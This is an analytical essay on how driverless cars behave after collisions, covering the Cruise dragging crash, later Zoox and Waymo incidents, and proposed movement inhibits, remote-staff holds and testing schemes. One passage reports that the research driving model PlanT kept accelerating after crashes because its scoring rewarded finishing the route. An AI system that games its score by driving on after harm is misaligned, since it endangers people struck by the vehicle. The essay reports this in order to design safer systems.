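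The car was already in the outermost lane and should have had no reason to move, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the ADS did not classify the position as a proper stopping place. Exponent calls the misclassification of the collision as a side impact the root cause and the map error a contributing factor. By its account, the car would probably not have moved without both errors, because a correct map would have shown that it had already completed the manoeuvre.

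The pull-over had the reasonable purpose of reaching a minimal risk condition away from traffic. Koopman suspects that earlier criticism of Cruise cars for blocking streets encouraged the design. In this case, pulling over offered almost no benefit because the car had stopped between the stationary Nissan and a cycle lane, on a street with a 25 mph limit.

### Evidence that the software did not use

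The ADS had tracked the pedestrian for about 35 seconds before the Nissan hit her. It had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not allow for one when planning its own route. After that impact, the tracking became intermittent. By the time the car itself hit her, the ADS was braking for something in the road that it could not reliably link to the pedestrian. Koopman argues that an ADS should not stop accounting for a pedestrian whom another vehicle has just hit a few feet away. The car's recent data were enough to suggest that she was still close by.

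A wide-angle camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs from contact until the final stop. The ADS detected the legs briefly but never classified or tracked them.

The wheels also showed signs that she was under the car. The anti-lock brakes activated as the left front wheel ran over her. Two seconds after the car started moving again, traction control activated because her body was resisting its motion. The left rear wheel then began turning at a different speed from the others, and at 5.8 seconds the ADS put the car into a degraded state, as it would for a mechanical fault. This ended the dragging, although the software never recognised that a person was under the car. Cruise's chief executive reportedly told colleagues that the car could otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet, or a full block, looking for a place to pull over.

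Exponent describes this last stop as immediate, while Koopman describes it as gradual. The timing supports Koopman. During the first stop, the car slowed at an average of 0.44 g, or about 4.3 m/s². At that rate, it would have stopped from 7.7 mph in about 0.8 seconds, but the last stop took three seconds. Cruise had five degraded states. In the fourth, a car slows gradually while steering towards a safe place. Only the fifth requires a quick stop in the lane.

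Remote staff had sound and pictures from the car within five seconds of the impact, about three seconds after it had started moving again. According to notes from Cruise's internal interviews, one worker could "see and hear the bumps" and another saw the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not interview either of them to check this. The first worker also remembered the pedestrian landing on the Cruise car's bonnet, which is doubtful because Exponent concluded from the video that she was face down on the road before contact.

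### What would have changed the outcome

Exponent calculated that the car could have stopped before hitting the pedestrian if it had begun braking 0.78 seconds before contact, when she landed in its lane. Koopman concludes that an immediate response would have avoided her. This is physically correct, but it assumes that the sensors and software needed no time to detect her.

However, the car could have reacted before she was in its lane. When the Nissan hit her, the Cruise car was roughly 23 metres from where it would hit her, and Exponent calculated that it needed less than 7 metres to stop. Exponent nevertheless concludes that the car might not have avoided her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Exponent's figures, unless the explanation is in the redacted passages.

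The Cruise car had also more than doubled its speed while she was crossing its lane, because the ADS predicted that she would have left the lane before the car arrived. Koopman thinks this may have broken a California rule that requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian on a crossing. Later that month NHTSA began investigating how Cruise cars behaved around pedestrians, based on two reported crashes and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crossings.

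By the standard of a human driver, the collision is easier to excuse than driving on afterwards. Exponent estimates that drivers take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and judges that a reasonable driver would probably also have hit the pedestrian. But it accepts that an attentive driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on.

The car would have stayed where it was after the first stop if it had located the impact correctly, and probably also if its map had been correct. Koopman proposes a more general safeguard, which is to have the car wait briefly for remote staff after a collision. If, for example, staff had connected after five seconds and taken another ten to look through the cameras, the car would have stood in the lane for about 15 seconds, and staff could have seen the pedestrian's legs before deciding anything.

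A remote stop command could have shortened the dragging but not prevented it. If a worker connected at 5 seconds and needed the 1.75 seconds assumed in the earlier example, the car would have started braking at 6.75 seconds, about two seconds before it actually came to rest. If the software had instead braked firmly on its own when traction control activated at 3.8 seconds, the car would have stopped by about 4.6 seconds.

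Koopman adds that a safety driver could have prevented the dragging, and argues that Cruise removed its safety drivers too early. He is probably right about the dragging, since a person in the driving seat would have felt the wheel go over something. It is less certain that a safety driver would have braked early enough to prevent the first impact.

### The recall of 950 vehicles

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), submitted on 2 November, covers the driverless software in 950 vehicles. It identifies a defect in the collision detection subsystem that could make a car pull over when it should stay stopped. Cruise said this could happen when the car hit someone who was low on the road ahead.

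The remedy was a software update to that subsystem. Cruise stated that a car with the update would have remained stationary on 2 October. The official form, Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), gives the same remedy, but neither the form nor Cruise's statement explains what the update changed. It may have improved how the software located an impact, in which case another unusual position could still cause an error. Or it may have stopped the car from pulling over after a wider range of collisions, which would be safer for somebody under the car but would leave more cars standing in traffic.

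Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over five million miles in total, too few to measure such a rate directly, so it based the estimate on past driving data and simulation. Bauranov's *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* puts Waymo's total at 200 million miles by February 2026. At Cruise's estimated rate, a fleet with the same defect would have had between 2 and 20 such collisions over that distance.

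In its summary of the recall, NHTSA warned that further movement after a crash could increase the risk of injury or cause another crash. Such movement injured the pedestrian in San Francisco, and a Waymo car later hit a metal barrier when it moved after a crash.

### The Zoox vehicle and the fallen rider

On 8 May 2025, a person on an e-scooter ran into an empty Zoox robotaxi that had stopped in San Francisco, and fell directly beside it. The robotaxi then started to move but did not touch the rider, whose minor injuries came from the collision. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) covers 270 vehicles, including robotaxis and test cars with drivers.

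The defect affected vehicles that were stationary, about to set off, or moving at less than 0.5 metres a second (about 1 mph). If a person was lying in certain spots right next to such a vehicle, the ADS could stop detecting them and drive on. Zoox called these scenarios rare but did not estimate how often they might occur.

The remedy was again a software update. Zoox found the cause and tested the update within a week, and had installed it on every affected vehicle in public use by 21 May. The recall report says only that the update addressed the problem, not whether the ADS now detects people in those positions, keeps track of them when its sensors no longer detect them, or waits for a remote worker before moving.

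Zoox said the same risk does not arise at higher speeds because its ADS is very unlikely to lose track of a person while the vehicle is moving, and because a separate system detects impacts and notifies remote staff. The second reason is less reassuring, since the May event also began with an impact. Either that system did not detect the impact with the scooter, or its alert did not keep the vehicle still. An impact alert protects a person on the ground only if the vehicle stays still until staff have checked the scene.

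In both the Cruise and Zoox cases, the ADS lost track of a person who was low down and very close to the vehicle. But the Cruise car was carrying out a pull-over designed for use after a collision, while the Zoox was resuming its journey, so correcting the pull-over alone would not have kept the Zoox still.

### The barrier and the parked vehicles

About eight months after the Cruise crash, a Waymo car hit a metal barrier while turning right. According to Waymo's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, the car pushed the barrier along with it, and the barrier's edge hit a parked postal van. (The SGO, or Standing General Order, requires companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles to NHTSA.) The car was still pushing the barrier as it slowed to pull over, and it damaged two more postal vans and two passenger cars before stopping at the right-hand side of the road. It is unclear whether anyone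 was aboard.

The car therefore hit four of the five parked vehicles while it was pulling over. If it had stopped when it struck the first van, it would not have hit the other four, but it would have stood in the road until somebody could remove the barrier.

The car seems to have moved continuously from the turn to the kerb, rather than stopping and then moving again. But the decision to pull over had the same weakness as Cruise's. A planner normally checks whether there is room for the car itself. With a barrier hooked to its front, the car took up more of the road, so a route that was wide enough before the collision was too narrow afterwards. A person trapped under a car also changes what it can safely do, even if the road ahead is clear.

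### Santa Monica and Scottsdale

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a nine-year-old who was crossing the road near an elementary school. According to the NTSB, the car was empty and had just dropped off a passenger outside the school. Waymo said the child stepped out from behind an SUV, and the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact (KQED, *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, 2026). It also said the child, who had minor injuries, walked to the pavement, and that it called 911.

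This account does not describe the car's movements after contact, so it cannot establish that the car behaved differently from the Cruise. Waymo's cars pull over after a collision without waiting for staff, so a move to the kerb would not be surprising. That move would be fairly safe once the child was on the pavement, but it matters whether anything prevented the car from moving before then. NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation and could find this out from the car's data. The agency noted that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby.

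Waymo's main argument is about the moments before contact. Its model predicts that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Even a correct prediction would not show how safely the car chose its next action. The Cruise crash shows that a car can brake better than a person and still make a worse decision after it stops.

An earlier Waymo case is a clearer example of a car that stayed still, although it had a passenger at the start. In Scottsdale, Arizona, in November 2025, a car stopped on a teenage passenger's foot as he was getting out. Waymo said that he had opened the door while the car was travelling at 35 mph and tried to leave before it stopped. A passer-by heard him scream and called for help. The car stayed on his foot until emergency services lifted it, and he went to hospital with moderate injuries.

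The stationary car was therefore causing him pain, but that doesn't mean it should have moved by itself. Rolling one way might have freed his foot and rolling the other way might have pulled him under the wheel, so somebody had to see how he was trapped before anyone could choose a direction.

### What the federal crash reports show

Bauranov, a consultant and former aviation safety researcher, claims that these events form a pattern. Writing in summer 2026, he says NHTSA's incident database shows robotaxis continuing to move after they hit cyclists, pedestrians and pets. He doesn't count or list the cases, or define "continuing to move", so his claim could cover anything from dragging a person to pulling over carefully after light contact.

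Crash reports do not always show whether a vehicle moved after a collision. In June 2025, the exit barrier of a Los Angeles car park closed as a Waymo car was setting off, and the car touched it. Waymo's *NHTSA SGO crash report* records the damage to the barrier but not what the car did afterwards. Waymo's report on a May 2024 collision with a rope in Phoenix, at 3 mph, similarly omits what the car did next.

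The table sets the Cruise crash beside six later cases.

| Case | Contact | What the vehicle did next | Further harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, San Francisco, 2023 | Ran over a pedestrian | Stopped, then pulled over | Dragged her about 20 feet |
| Waymo, Phoenix, 2024 | Touched a rope | Not stated | None reported |
| Waymo, metal barrier, 2024 | Hit a barrier while turning | Kept moving and pulled over | Hit four more parked vehicles |
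| Zoox, San Francisco, 2025 | E-scooter rider ran into it | Began to move | None |
| Waymo, Los Angeles, 2025 | Touched a car-park barrier | Not stated | None reported |
| Waymo, Scottsdale, 2025 | Stopped on a passenger's foot | Stayed there | Foot trapped until crews arrived |
| Waymo, Santa Monica, 2026 | Hit a child | Not stated in Waymo's account as reported by KQED | Not stated |

The vehicle moved after contact in two of the six later cases and stayed put in one. In the other three, it is unknown whether the vehicle moved, so the share that moved could be anywhere from two to five in six. The six are also not a random sample, since several are known only because they drew a recall, an investigation or press coverage, so they cannot be used to estimate a rate for the whole database.

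The two confirmed cases support only part of Bauranov's claim. The vehicles did keep moving after contact, and in one case this caused more damage. But in one case the robotaxi hit a barrier and in the other a rider hit the robotaxi, so neither involved a robotaxi hitting a cyclist, a pedestrian or a pet. KQED reported that Waymo cars also struck a cat and a dog in the San Francisco area in late 2025, but its brief account does not cover what the cars did next. Bauranov may have found better examples in the database, but nobody can check the pattern until he identifies them.

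To count the cases properly, a researcher would have to read every narrative and sort it into moved, stayed or not stated. The count would still be a minimum, because companies write the narratives and may leave out the most important part. Koopman found that Cruise left the dragging out of its first two reports to NHTSA, filed a day and about a week after the crash. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging by the morning after the crash, but Cruise included it only in a third report a month after the crash. Anyone searching the database in mid-October 2023 would have put the most serious known case under "not stated".

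The reporting rules create other limits. Bauranov points out that they exclude near-misses and that Tesla's summaries are redacted. The Zoox event was reportable because a scooter hit the vehicle. If the rider had fallen beside the vehicle without hitting it, and the vehicle had then set off and missed them, there might have been no crash to report, although the danger would have been the same.

The reports also do not show whether moving was the wrong choice. After touching a rope at 3 mph, a driver would normally check for damage and then clear the entrance. A useful count would include whether a person or object was still touching the vehicle when it moved, how far it moved, and whether anyone had approved the movement. The vehicles' logs probably contain most of this. A regulator could require companies to report it for every collision with a person, which would make Bauranov's claim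 easy to test.

### What the three movements had in common

The Cruise car and the Zoox had both stopped before they made the dangerous movement. If they had stayed still, the pedestrian would not have been dragged and the rider would not have been at risk from a moving vehicle. The Waymo in the barrier case apparently did not stop first, but most of the damage also came from an automatic manoeuvre after the first contact.

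Checking for a clear path before moving would not have prevented any of these movements. The road ahead of the Cruise car was clear, but the pedestrian was under the car. The scooter rider was beside the Zoox, and the barrier was attached to the Waymo. Each vehicle also moved for a different immediate reason, so correcting one function would leave others able to set a car in motion. This is a strong argument for a hold that blocks all automatic movement after a possible injury, no matter which part of the software requests the movement.

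## Deciding which behaviours to disable after a dangerous event

After a collision, an empty vehicle needs a rule for what it may still do by itself. The simplest rule forbids the vehicle to start moving on its own until a person has checked the scene. The argument for making this the default has four premises.

1. A dangerous event is evidence that the vehicle's picture of its surroundings is wrong.
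2. The vehicle relies on that picture to choose its next action.
3. Staying still usually does less harm than moving, and is easier to undo.
4. Somebody with independent information can soon check the scene.

In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, Koopman (2024) similarly thinks that, while the technology is immature, it is unwise to let an ADS move a vehicle after an injury crash without a human driver or a very fast response from a remote operator. He argues from a single crash, so each premise is worth testing against other events and roads.

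### How much an event reveals

The Cruise crash fits the argument well. Carrier Management (2024), an insurance trade publication, reported that the software had misjudged the pedestrian's position, the point of impact and the car's position.

Other collisions are weaker evidence. If a human driver runs into the back of a robotaxi at a red light, the robotaxi may have tracked the other car correctly throughout. An event is strong evidence that the ADS has a wrong picture of its surroundings only if it happens much more often when that picture is wrong than when it is right. Suppose an ADS loses track of somebody nearby in 1 of every 1,000 stops, and an unexplained jolt accompanies half of those stops but only 0.5% of the others. Most jolts would still be harmless, but the chance that the ADS has lost somebody would be about 9% after a jolt, roughly ninety times the overall rate of 0.1%.

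If a designer exempts collisions that the ADS predicted correctly, the ADS is checking its own accuracy. The exemption is safer if a separate sensor, such as an accelerometer, has to confirm the location and force of the impact.

### What the next action relies on

A car can perform some actions, such as switching on its hazard lights, without knowing what is around it, but pulling over requires clear space ahead, beside and beneath it. Reversing along the path it has just driven may also be unsafe, because a person the front wheels have passed over may be lying between the front and rear wheels.

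The planning software may also have no suitable response to a crash. In simulator tests described in *PlanT 2.0* (2025), a driving model trained on examples often kept accelerating after a collision and hit things again. Its examples were all of successful drives, so none showed what to do after a crash. The scoring could even favour accelerating away, because the model might then finish its route and score better despite the collision penalties, whereas staying put risked a "vehicle blocked" penalty that could end the route.

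PlanT is a research model, so the result does not show how a commercial ADS would behave. The result is still a good reason to put the inhibit in a controller separate from the planner, one that can block movement whatever the planner outputs.

### Places where staying still is worse

Waiting is the better default on most city streets, because moving the car unnecessarily can cause an injury that nobody can undo, while waiting unnecessarily may delay it by only two minutes. However, another driver on a motorway or a train on a level crossing may hit the stationary car before anybody has looked underneath it.

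Fire is another exception. Waymo warns crews that a battery fire can take up to 24 hours to put out, and suggests they consider letting the battery burn while they protect the surrounding area. An empty car that starts to smoke beside a building should therefore move away while it still can, provided nobody is close to it. If the smoke follows a collision with a person, both staying and moving may be unacceptable, and the car can help most by having the fire service called at once.

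These exceptions depend on the car's position, which the car may have estimated wrongly. It should therefore determine whether an exception applies before any dangerous event occurs. A car that has driven at 100 km/h for ten minutes is almost certainly on a motorway, whatever its map shows. Recognising a level crossing requires a position accurate to a few metres, so the car should record that it is on one as it drives onto the tracks.

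The exception should also be narrow. It could permit a single move at walking pace to a place chosen in advance. A limit on motor torque would stop the car if something held it back, as the pedestrian's body did in the Cruise crash.

### If nobody answers

The fourth premise fails if the radio link is down, or if staff have too many requests to handle, as happened during the San Francisco blackout. For these cases, a designer has to choose between a hold that expires after a set time and one that lasts until somebody lifts it.

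A lasting hold is safer than an expiring one for anybody under the car. Its time limit can trigger a call for a crew instead of letting the car move. An expiring hold would clear the road without help, but it would release the most unchecked cars when staff were busiest. In the few places where standing still is very dangerous, the car can use the narrow exception to the hold.

Under Tesla's design, a Model Y robotaxi that has been in a collision should stop, park, disable autonomous mode where possible and stay put until Tesla's field team or the emergency services have finished investigating at the scene. A Tesla representative must then review the incident and explicitly start autonomous mode. Staff can still move the car remotely while autonomous mode is disabled.

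### The objection about blocked streets

An operator that makes every car wait after every bump will block traffic more often and receive more complaints. By the summer of 2023, San Francisco's emergency services had made dozens of complaints about robotaxis that blocked roads or disrupted their work.

Koopman accepts that a car should normally leave the travel lanes quickly, but argues that conditions after a collision are uncertain enough to justify a brief wait for remote staff, regardless of public pressure. He also wants the position of every vulnerable road user, including anyone who may be under the car, to be unambiguous before it moves.

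A rough calculation supports a two-minute hold. Suppose ten cars a minute arrive behind the stopped robotaxi and none can pass. Each hold then delays 20 cars by an average of one minute, ignoring the time the queue takes to clear. If a person is under the robotaxi in two of every 100 holds, then 100 holds delay other drivers by about 33 hours in total and save two people from being run over again.

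The reply is much weaker if the wait is long, because the total delay grows with the square of the waiting time. Holding a vehicle for an hour on the same street delays 600 cars by an average of half an hour each, so 100 such holds would cause 30,000 hours of delay. An ambulance might also be in the queue. Koopman's argument therefore depends on the operator having enough staff to keep the wait short.

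Some holds also end with the vehicle being towed. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a comparison of driverless and human crashes, warns against treating a tow as proof of serious damage. Operators also tow cars because an impact has knocked a sensor out of calibration, because a safety system has a fault, or only because company policy forbids the car to resume its trip. A strict inhibit can therefore make minor collisions look more serious in crash reports than they were.

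### Matching inhibits to events

Banning all movement is a good default, but a developer can choose more precisely which behaviours to disable. For each combination of event and behaviour, the developer considers which assumptions the behaviour relies on, whether the event undermines them, what disadvantages disabling the behaviour would have, and who may re-enable it and on what evidence.

If a car's wheels slip for no known reason while it is pulling over, something may be holding the car back. Pulling over depends on the car being able to roll freely, but disabling the manoeuvre leaves the car in the lane. If the road is icy and every driven wheel slipped in the same way, ice is a likely explanation, but a person still has to check that nothing is caught under the car.

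The first table sets out the assumptions and costs for six behaviours.

| Behaviour | What it assumes | Cost of disabling it |
|---|---|---|
| Pulling over | Clear space ahead, beside and beneath; nothing attached to the car | The car stays in traffic |
| Reversing | Nobody behind or beneath the car | The car cannot back away from a hazard |
| Moving powered doors | Nobody in the path of the door | Crews have to open the doors by hand |
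| Restarting the computers | Sound electrics, and no vital record held only in working memory | A software fault may persist |
| Accepting a remote path | A genuine command from someone who can see the relevant space | A crew has to travel to the car |
| Resuming the trip | A sound vehicle and a correct picture | Lost fares and a recovery journey |

The second table applies them to six events. "No" means the behaviour stays disabled until somebody lifts the inhibit. "Limited" means the car may do it under a restriction explained below.

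| Event | Pull over | Reverse | Move doors | Restart | Accept remote path | Resume trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with a person or unknown object | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Loss of track of someone close | No | No | No | Limited | No | No |
| Unexplained wheel slip | No | No | No | Limited | No | No |
| Sensor damage | Limited | Limited | Limited | Limited | Limited | No |
| Water | Limited | Limited | No | No | Limited | No |
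| Tampering | No | No | No | No | No | No |

In a limited restart, the car restarts only after it has stored its latched faults and its record of nearby people. After a collision, storing this data does not make a restart safe, because supplying low-voltage power to a crashed car could start an electrical fire, as Tesla warns.

A car with a damaged sensor may move slowly through space that its other sensors still cover. A car in rising water may move away from deeper water, usually back the way it came, since it has just driven through that stretch. It should not resume its trip afterwards, because submersion increases the risk of a battery fire.

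If two events happen together, the stricter entry applies. A collision that breaks a sensor counts as a contact, so the car stays where it is.

The third table covers the right to lift each inhibit. Lifting one does not release the vehicle, which needs a separate decision.

| Event | Who may lift the inhibit | On what evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with a person or unknown object | Someone at the car, or remote staff if cameras cover all the space beneath it | Everybody is accounted for and nothing is attached to the car |
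| Loss of track of someone close | Remote staff | Recordings show the person leaving, and a live view shows that the hidden space is clear |
| Unexplained wheel slip | Someone at the car | A known cause, and nothing under or around the wheels |
| Sensor damage | A technician | The repaired sensor agrees with the others |
| Water | A technician | No water in the electrical parts |
| Tampering | Security staff and someone at the car | Verified software, intact panels and nobody close by |

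The inhibit in the tampering row could let a prankster strand a car by covering a sensor. Kröger and Brettin give high priority to preventing malicious or accidental use of a vehicle's controls. A sensible compromise is to let remote staff lift the inhibit when the cameras show that somebody only hung a jacket over a sensor and left.

The scheme also needs to cover police instructions. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises a British proposal for guidance on the new UN rules, under which an ADS would need strategies for responding to instructions such as "stop after collision" and "move out of way". An order to stop can take effect immediately. But if an officer waves on a car that has just hit somebody, the ADS has to interpret the gesture through sensors that may have failed. The officer should instead speak to the remote operator, who can lift the inhibit.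 The proposal would let manufacturers rely on this kind of remote intervention or let the officer drive.

### What must stay on

An inhibit should block movement without shutting down the functions that keep the stopped car safe. Among these, the brake hold, lights, communication and recording should continue after every event for as long as the car has power.

Tesla's plan covers all four, with camera recordings from before and after the event. After a collision, the car also unlocks its doors, which lets rescuers in without any powered movement.

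Three minutes after the Cruise crash, remote staff received a 14-second video that showed the collision but not the dragging. Anyone who relied on it would have thought the car had simply stopped. Recording should therefore continue until a crew has finished at the scene, and staff should be able to see the live view alongside the saved video.

### Weighing a wait against a move

Inhibiting movement can be right on one road and wrong on another. Let p be the chance that a person is under the car, r the chance per minute that another vehicle hits the car while it waits, and t the wait in minutes. Assume that moving would certainly injure a person underneath, that a check would certainly find them, and that both kinds of harm are equally severe. Moving at once then carries a risk of p and waiting carries a risk of about r × t, so inhibiting movement is safer when p is greater than r × t.

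With a 2% chance that somebody is under the car and a two-minute wait, the results are as follows. The figures are illustrative.

| Place | Chance of being hit, per minute | Risk of waiting | Risk of moving at once | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow street | 0.05% | 0.1% | 2% | Wait |
| Motorway lane | 2% | About 4% | 2% | Move |

Waiting remains the better choice for up to 40 minutes on the slow street, but on the motorway it is better only if somebody can check within a minute. If the sensors suggest that the car hit a person, however, p might be 10%, and waiting up to five minutes would be justified even on the motorway.

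Real checks sometimes miss people. If q is the chance that a check finds a person under the car, waiting is worthwhile when p × q is greater than r × t. On the slow street, this holds if staff find more than one in twenty of the people under cars. It is therefore worth waiting for staff to check even a poor camera view, if they can answer quickly.

The slow-street result would hold even if the estimated chance of being hit were wrong by a factor of ten. The motorway result is much less certain, because it reverses if p is more than twice its assumed value or r is less than half its assumed value. Operators would need evidence from their own roads before programming an exception.

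The rule also leaves out several things that could change the answer:

- The two harms are rarely equal. A rear-end collision on a slow street may only dent two cars, while one on a motorway may kill several people.
- A vehicle that hits the stationary car may also injure the person underneath, so waiting does not fully protect them.
- Moving does not remove all the traffic risk, since another vehicle may hit the car on its way to the shoulder or after it gets there.
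- The danger from behind changes. It may be greatest in the first seconds and then fall as a queue forms.
- Delay to an ambulance counts for nothing in the calculation.
- Many people would judge an operator more harshly for driving over somebody than for leaving a car where another driver hit it.

Designers can make this calculation beforehand for each type of event and road, and store the result as a fixed rule. The car should not make it after the event, because it would estimate p from a picture of its surroundings that may be wrong.

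### Pausing the fleet

A dangerous event in one car is also evidence about every other car with the same software. Cruise kept its driverless cars running after the October 2023 crash, with its leaders citing the company's overall safety record and calling the event extremely rare. It paused the whole driverless fleet on 26 October, 24 days after the crash and two days after California suspended its permits, but kept its supervised test cars on the road.

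Zoox acted much faster in May 2025, pausing all driverless operations after the scooter incident and resuming service 13 days later, once its cars had the corrected software. The decision to pause was probably easier for Zoox because its fleet was small and it had seen what happened to Cruise.

Koopman argues that some form of safety stand-down should be a reflex after a high-profile loss. The main objection is that a rare event does not justify stopping a whole service. If Cruise's fleet drove 40,000 miles a day, it would have covered 960,000 miles in the 24 days after the crash. At a rate of one such event in about five million miles, the chance of a repeat in that time would be 17%, although a rate estimated from one event is very uncertain. Cruise later estimated a rate of one in 10 million to 100 million miles, which gives a chance of 1% to 9%. But the review behind that estimate took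 about three weeks, so the estimate was not available the day after the crash.

A pause may also reduce safety if passengers switch to human drivers who crash more often. Bauranov gives a US rate of 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025. At that rate, 960,000 miles of human driving would lead to about 0.01 deaths, so even a perfectly safe robotaxi fleet would save very few lives in 24 days. Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so this comparison is incomplete, but it suggests that a short pause reduces safety only slightly.

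Once engineers know the cause, they can end a full pause before the final repair by disabling one behaviour in every car. Cruise could have disabled the pull-over after collisions, though its cars would then have blocked more lanes. Zoox could not have done the same, because its defect could appear whenever a stationary car set off, which a taxi must do on every trip.

A pause should start automatically after a defined event, such as contact with a person followed by further movement, rather than depend on someone's first impression. Cruise initially classed the crash as minor, apparently because of poor communication between teams, and raised it to a major injury crash only two hours later, a delay that an automatic trigger would avoid. The operator should then recall the cars in stages, since stopping them all where they are would repeat the Wuhan outage.

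Bauranov proposes that when one operator's vehicles show a hazardous behaviour, the US road safety regulator could order every operator to test for it, correct it and prove the correction by a deadline. The proposal is modelled on the US aviation regulator's directives, which define an unsafe condition and leave each airline to show how it has dealt with that condition.

If the regulator had issued such a directive in late 2023, ordering every operator to test whether its cars could move beside a person they had stopped tracking, Zoox might have found its defect before the scooter crash. But the regulator would need new powers from Congress, and Bauranov reports that it lost a quarter of its staff in 2025. Its engineers would also have to describe the behaviour broadly enough to cover different software but precisely enough to test.

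### Testing an inhibit

An inhibit is useful only if it works when other software has failed. Verification starts with a hazard analysis, in which engineers ask how each inhibit could fail. It might not trigger, it might trigger too late, another program might bypass it, or a restart might clear it. Koopman recommends tracking even rare situations of this kind until engineers have resolved them, because severe consequences can make a rare event an unacceptable risk.

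The Cruise car moved again almost as soon as it stopped, so an inhibit that waits until the car is stationary to check what happened would probably act too late. The inhibit should latch at the moment of impact, let the brakes finish stopping the car, and then block any request for drive power.

The next step is fault injection, which means introducing faults deliberately to see how the system responds. Useful faults include:

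- reporting a frontal impact as a side impact
- deleting a nearby pedestrian from the list of tracked objects
- freezing the planner, or restarting it during a hold
- cutting the radio link just before staff answer
- replaying an old release command

In each test, engineers should measure power at the drive motors, because an "inhibited" message on a screen shows only that one program has recorded the car as unable to move.

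Developers can run many thousands of such tests in simulation, but if the score rewards progress along the route, as it did for PlanT, they may unintentionally train or select software that drives away from crashes. Software should fail a test of the inhibit if the car moves at all after contact, however well it completes the rest of the route.

Engineers can then run staged tests on a closed site to check what simulation may get wrong. They can place a dummy under the bumper, beside a wheel and partly beneath the car, in several postures and in the dark. They can also hook a barrier to the front of the car or put one wheel on a slippery plate. If 300 representative trials produce no failure, engineers can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 1%. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence would take about 30,000 failure-free trials, which is practical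 only in simulation.

A second copy of the same inhibit would not help much if both copies shared a mistake. Kröger and Brettin cite experience from nuclear plants, where adding identical components could not make vital safety systems extremely reliable, so engineers also needed different designs. In a driverless car, one inhibit might use the ADS's tracked objects while another used only accelerometers and wheel speeds.

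The tests should also include harmless events, such as potholes, kerbs and a football hitting the door. If a fleet drives 100,000 miles a day and makes one unnecessary hold every 1,000 miles, staff must handle 100 false alarms a day. Too many false alarms could delay the response to a real collision, or lead staff to approve movement without checking carefully. Koopman therefore wants regular exercises that involve contractors, operations staff and senior managers, and include calling the emergency services.

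### What standards and regulators require

UL 4600 is a standard for an autonomous vehicle's safety case, the structured argument and evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe. The third edition, published in March 2023, added requirements on behaviour after an incident, according to UL Solutions' *UL 4600 Edition 3 Updates Incorporate Autonomous Trucking*. UL Standards & Engagement, which publishes the standard, says a safety case should describe how functions such as braking and fallback respond, along with their timing assumptions and the tests, simulations or field data that support them.

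A developer could use the three tables above as part of that evidence. But UL Standards & Engagement says that UL 4600 sets no pass-or-fail criteria and no acceptable level of risk. So one company could argue for staying still after every contact and another for pulling over after most of them. An assessor would then have to judge which company had better evidence.

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium gives more specific advice. Its *AVSC Best Practice for Automated Driving System-Dedicated Vehicle (ADS-DV) Immediate Post-Crash Behaviors* (SAE International, 2025) recommends how to choose and evaluate what a vehicle does immediately after a crash, and includes scenarios for three factors that affect the choice. As a best practice, it binds a company only if the company adopts it or a law or contract requires it.

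The UN rules of June 2026 also rely on a safety case, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The proposal for the global technical regulation calls for virtual, track and road tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs's summary. An inhibit could readily be tested in all three, and in-service monitoring could cover its false alarms and failures.

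Some laws address how a vehicle may move after a crash, but not in enough detail to settle which movements to disable. *Duties following crashes involving motor vehicles equipped with an automated driving system*, a section of the Utah Code, requires a vehicle to remain at the scene when the state's ordinary crash law requires it, consistent with the vehicle's ability to reach a minimal risk condition. A car would probably comply whether it stayed in its lane or pulled over to the nearest kerb, so the law does not necessarily prohibit it from moving with somebody underneath.
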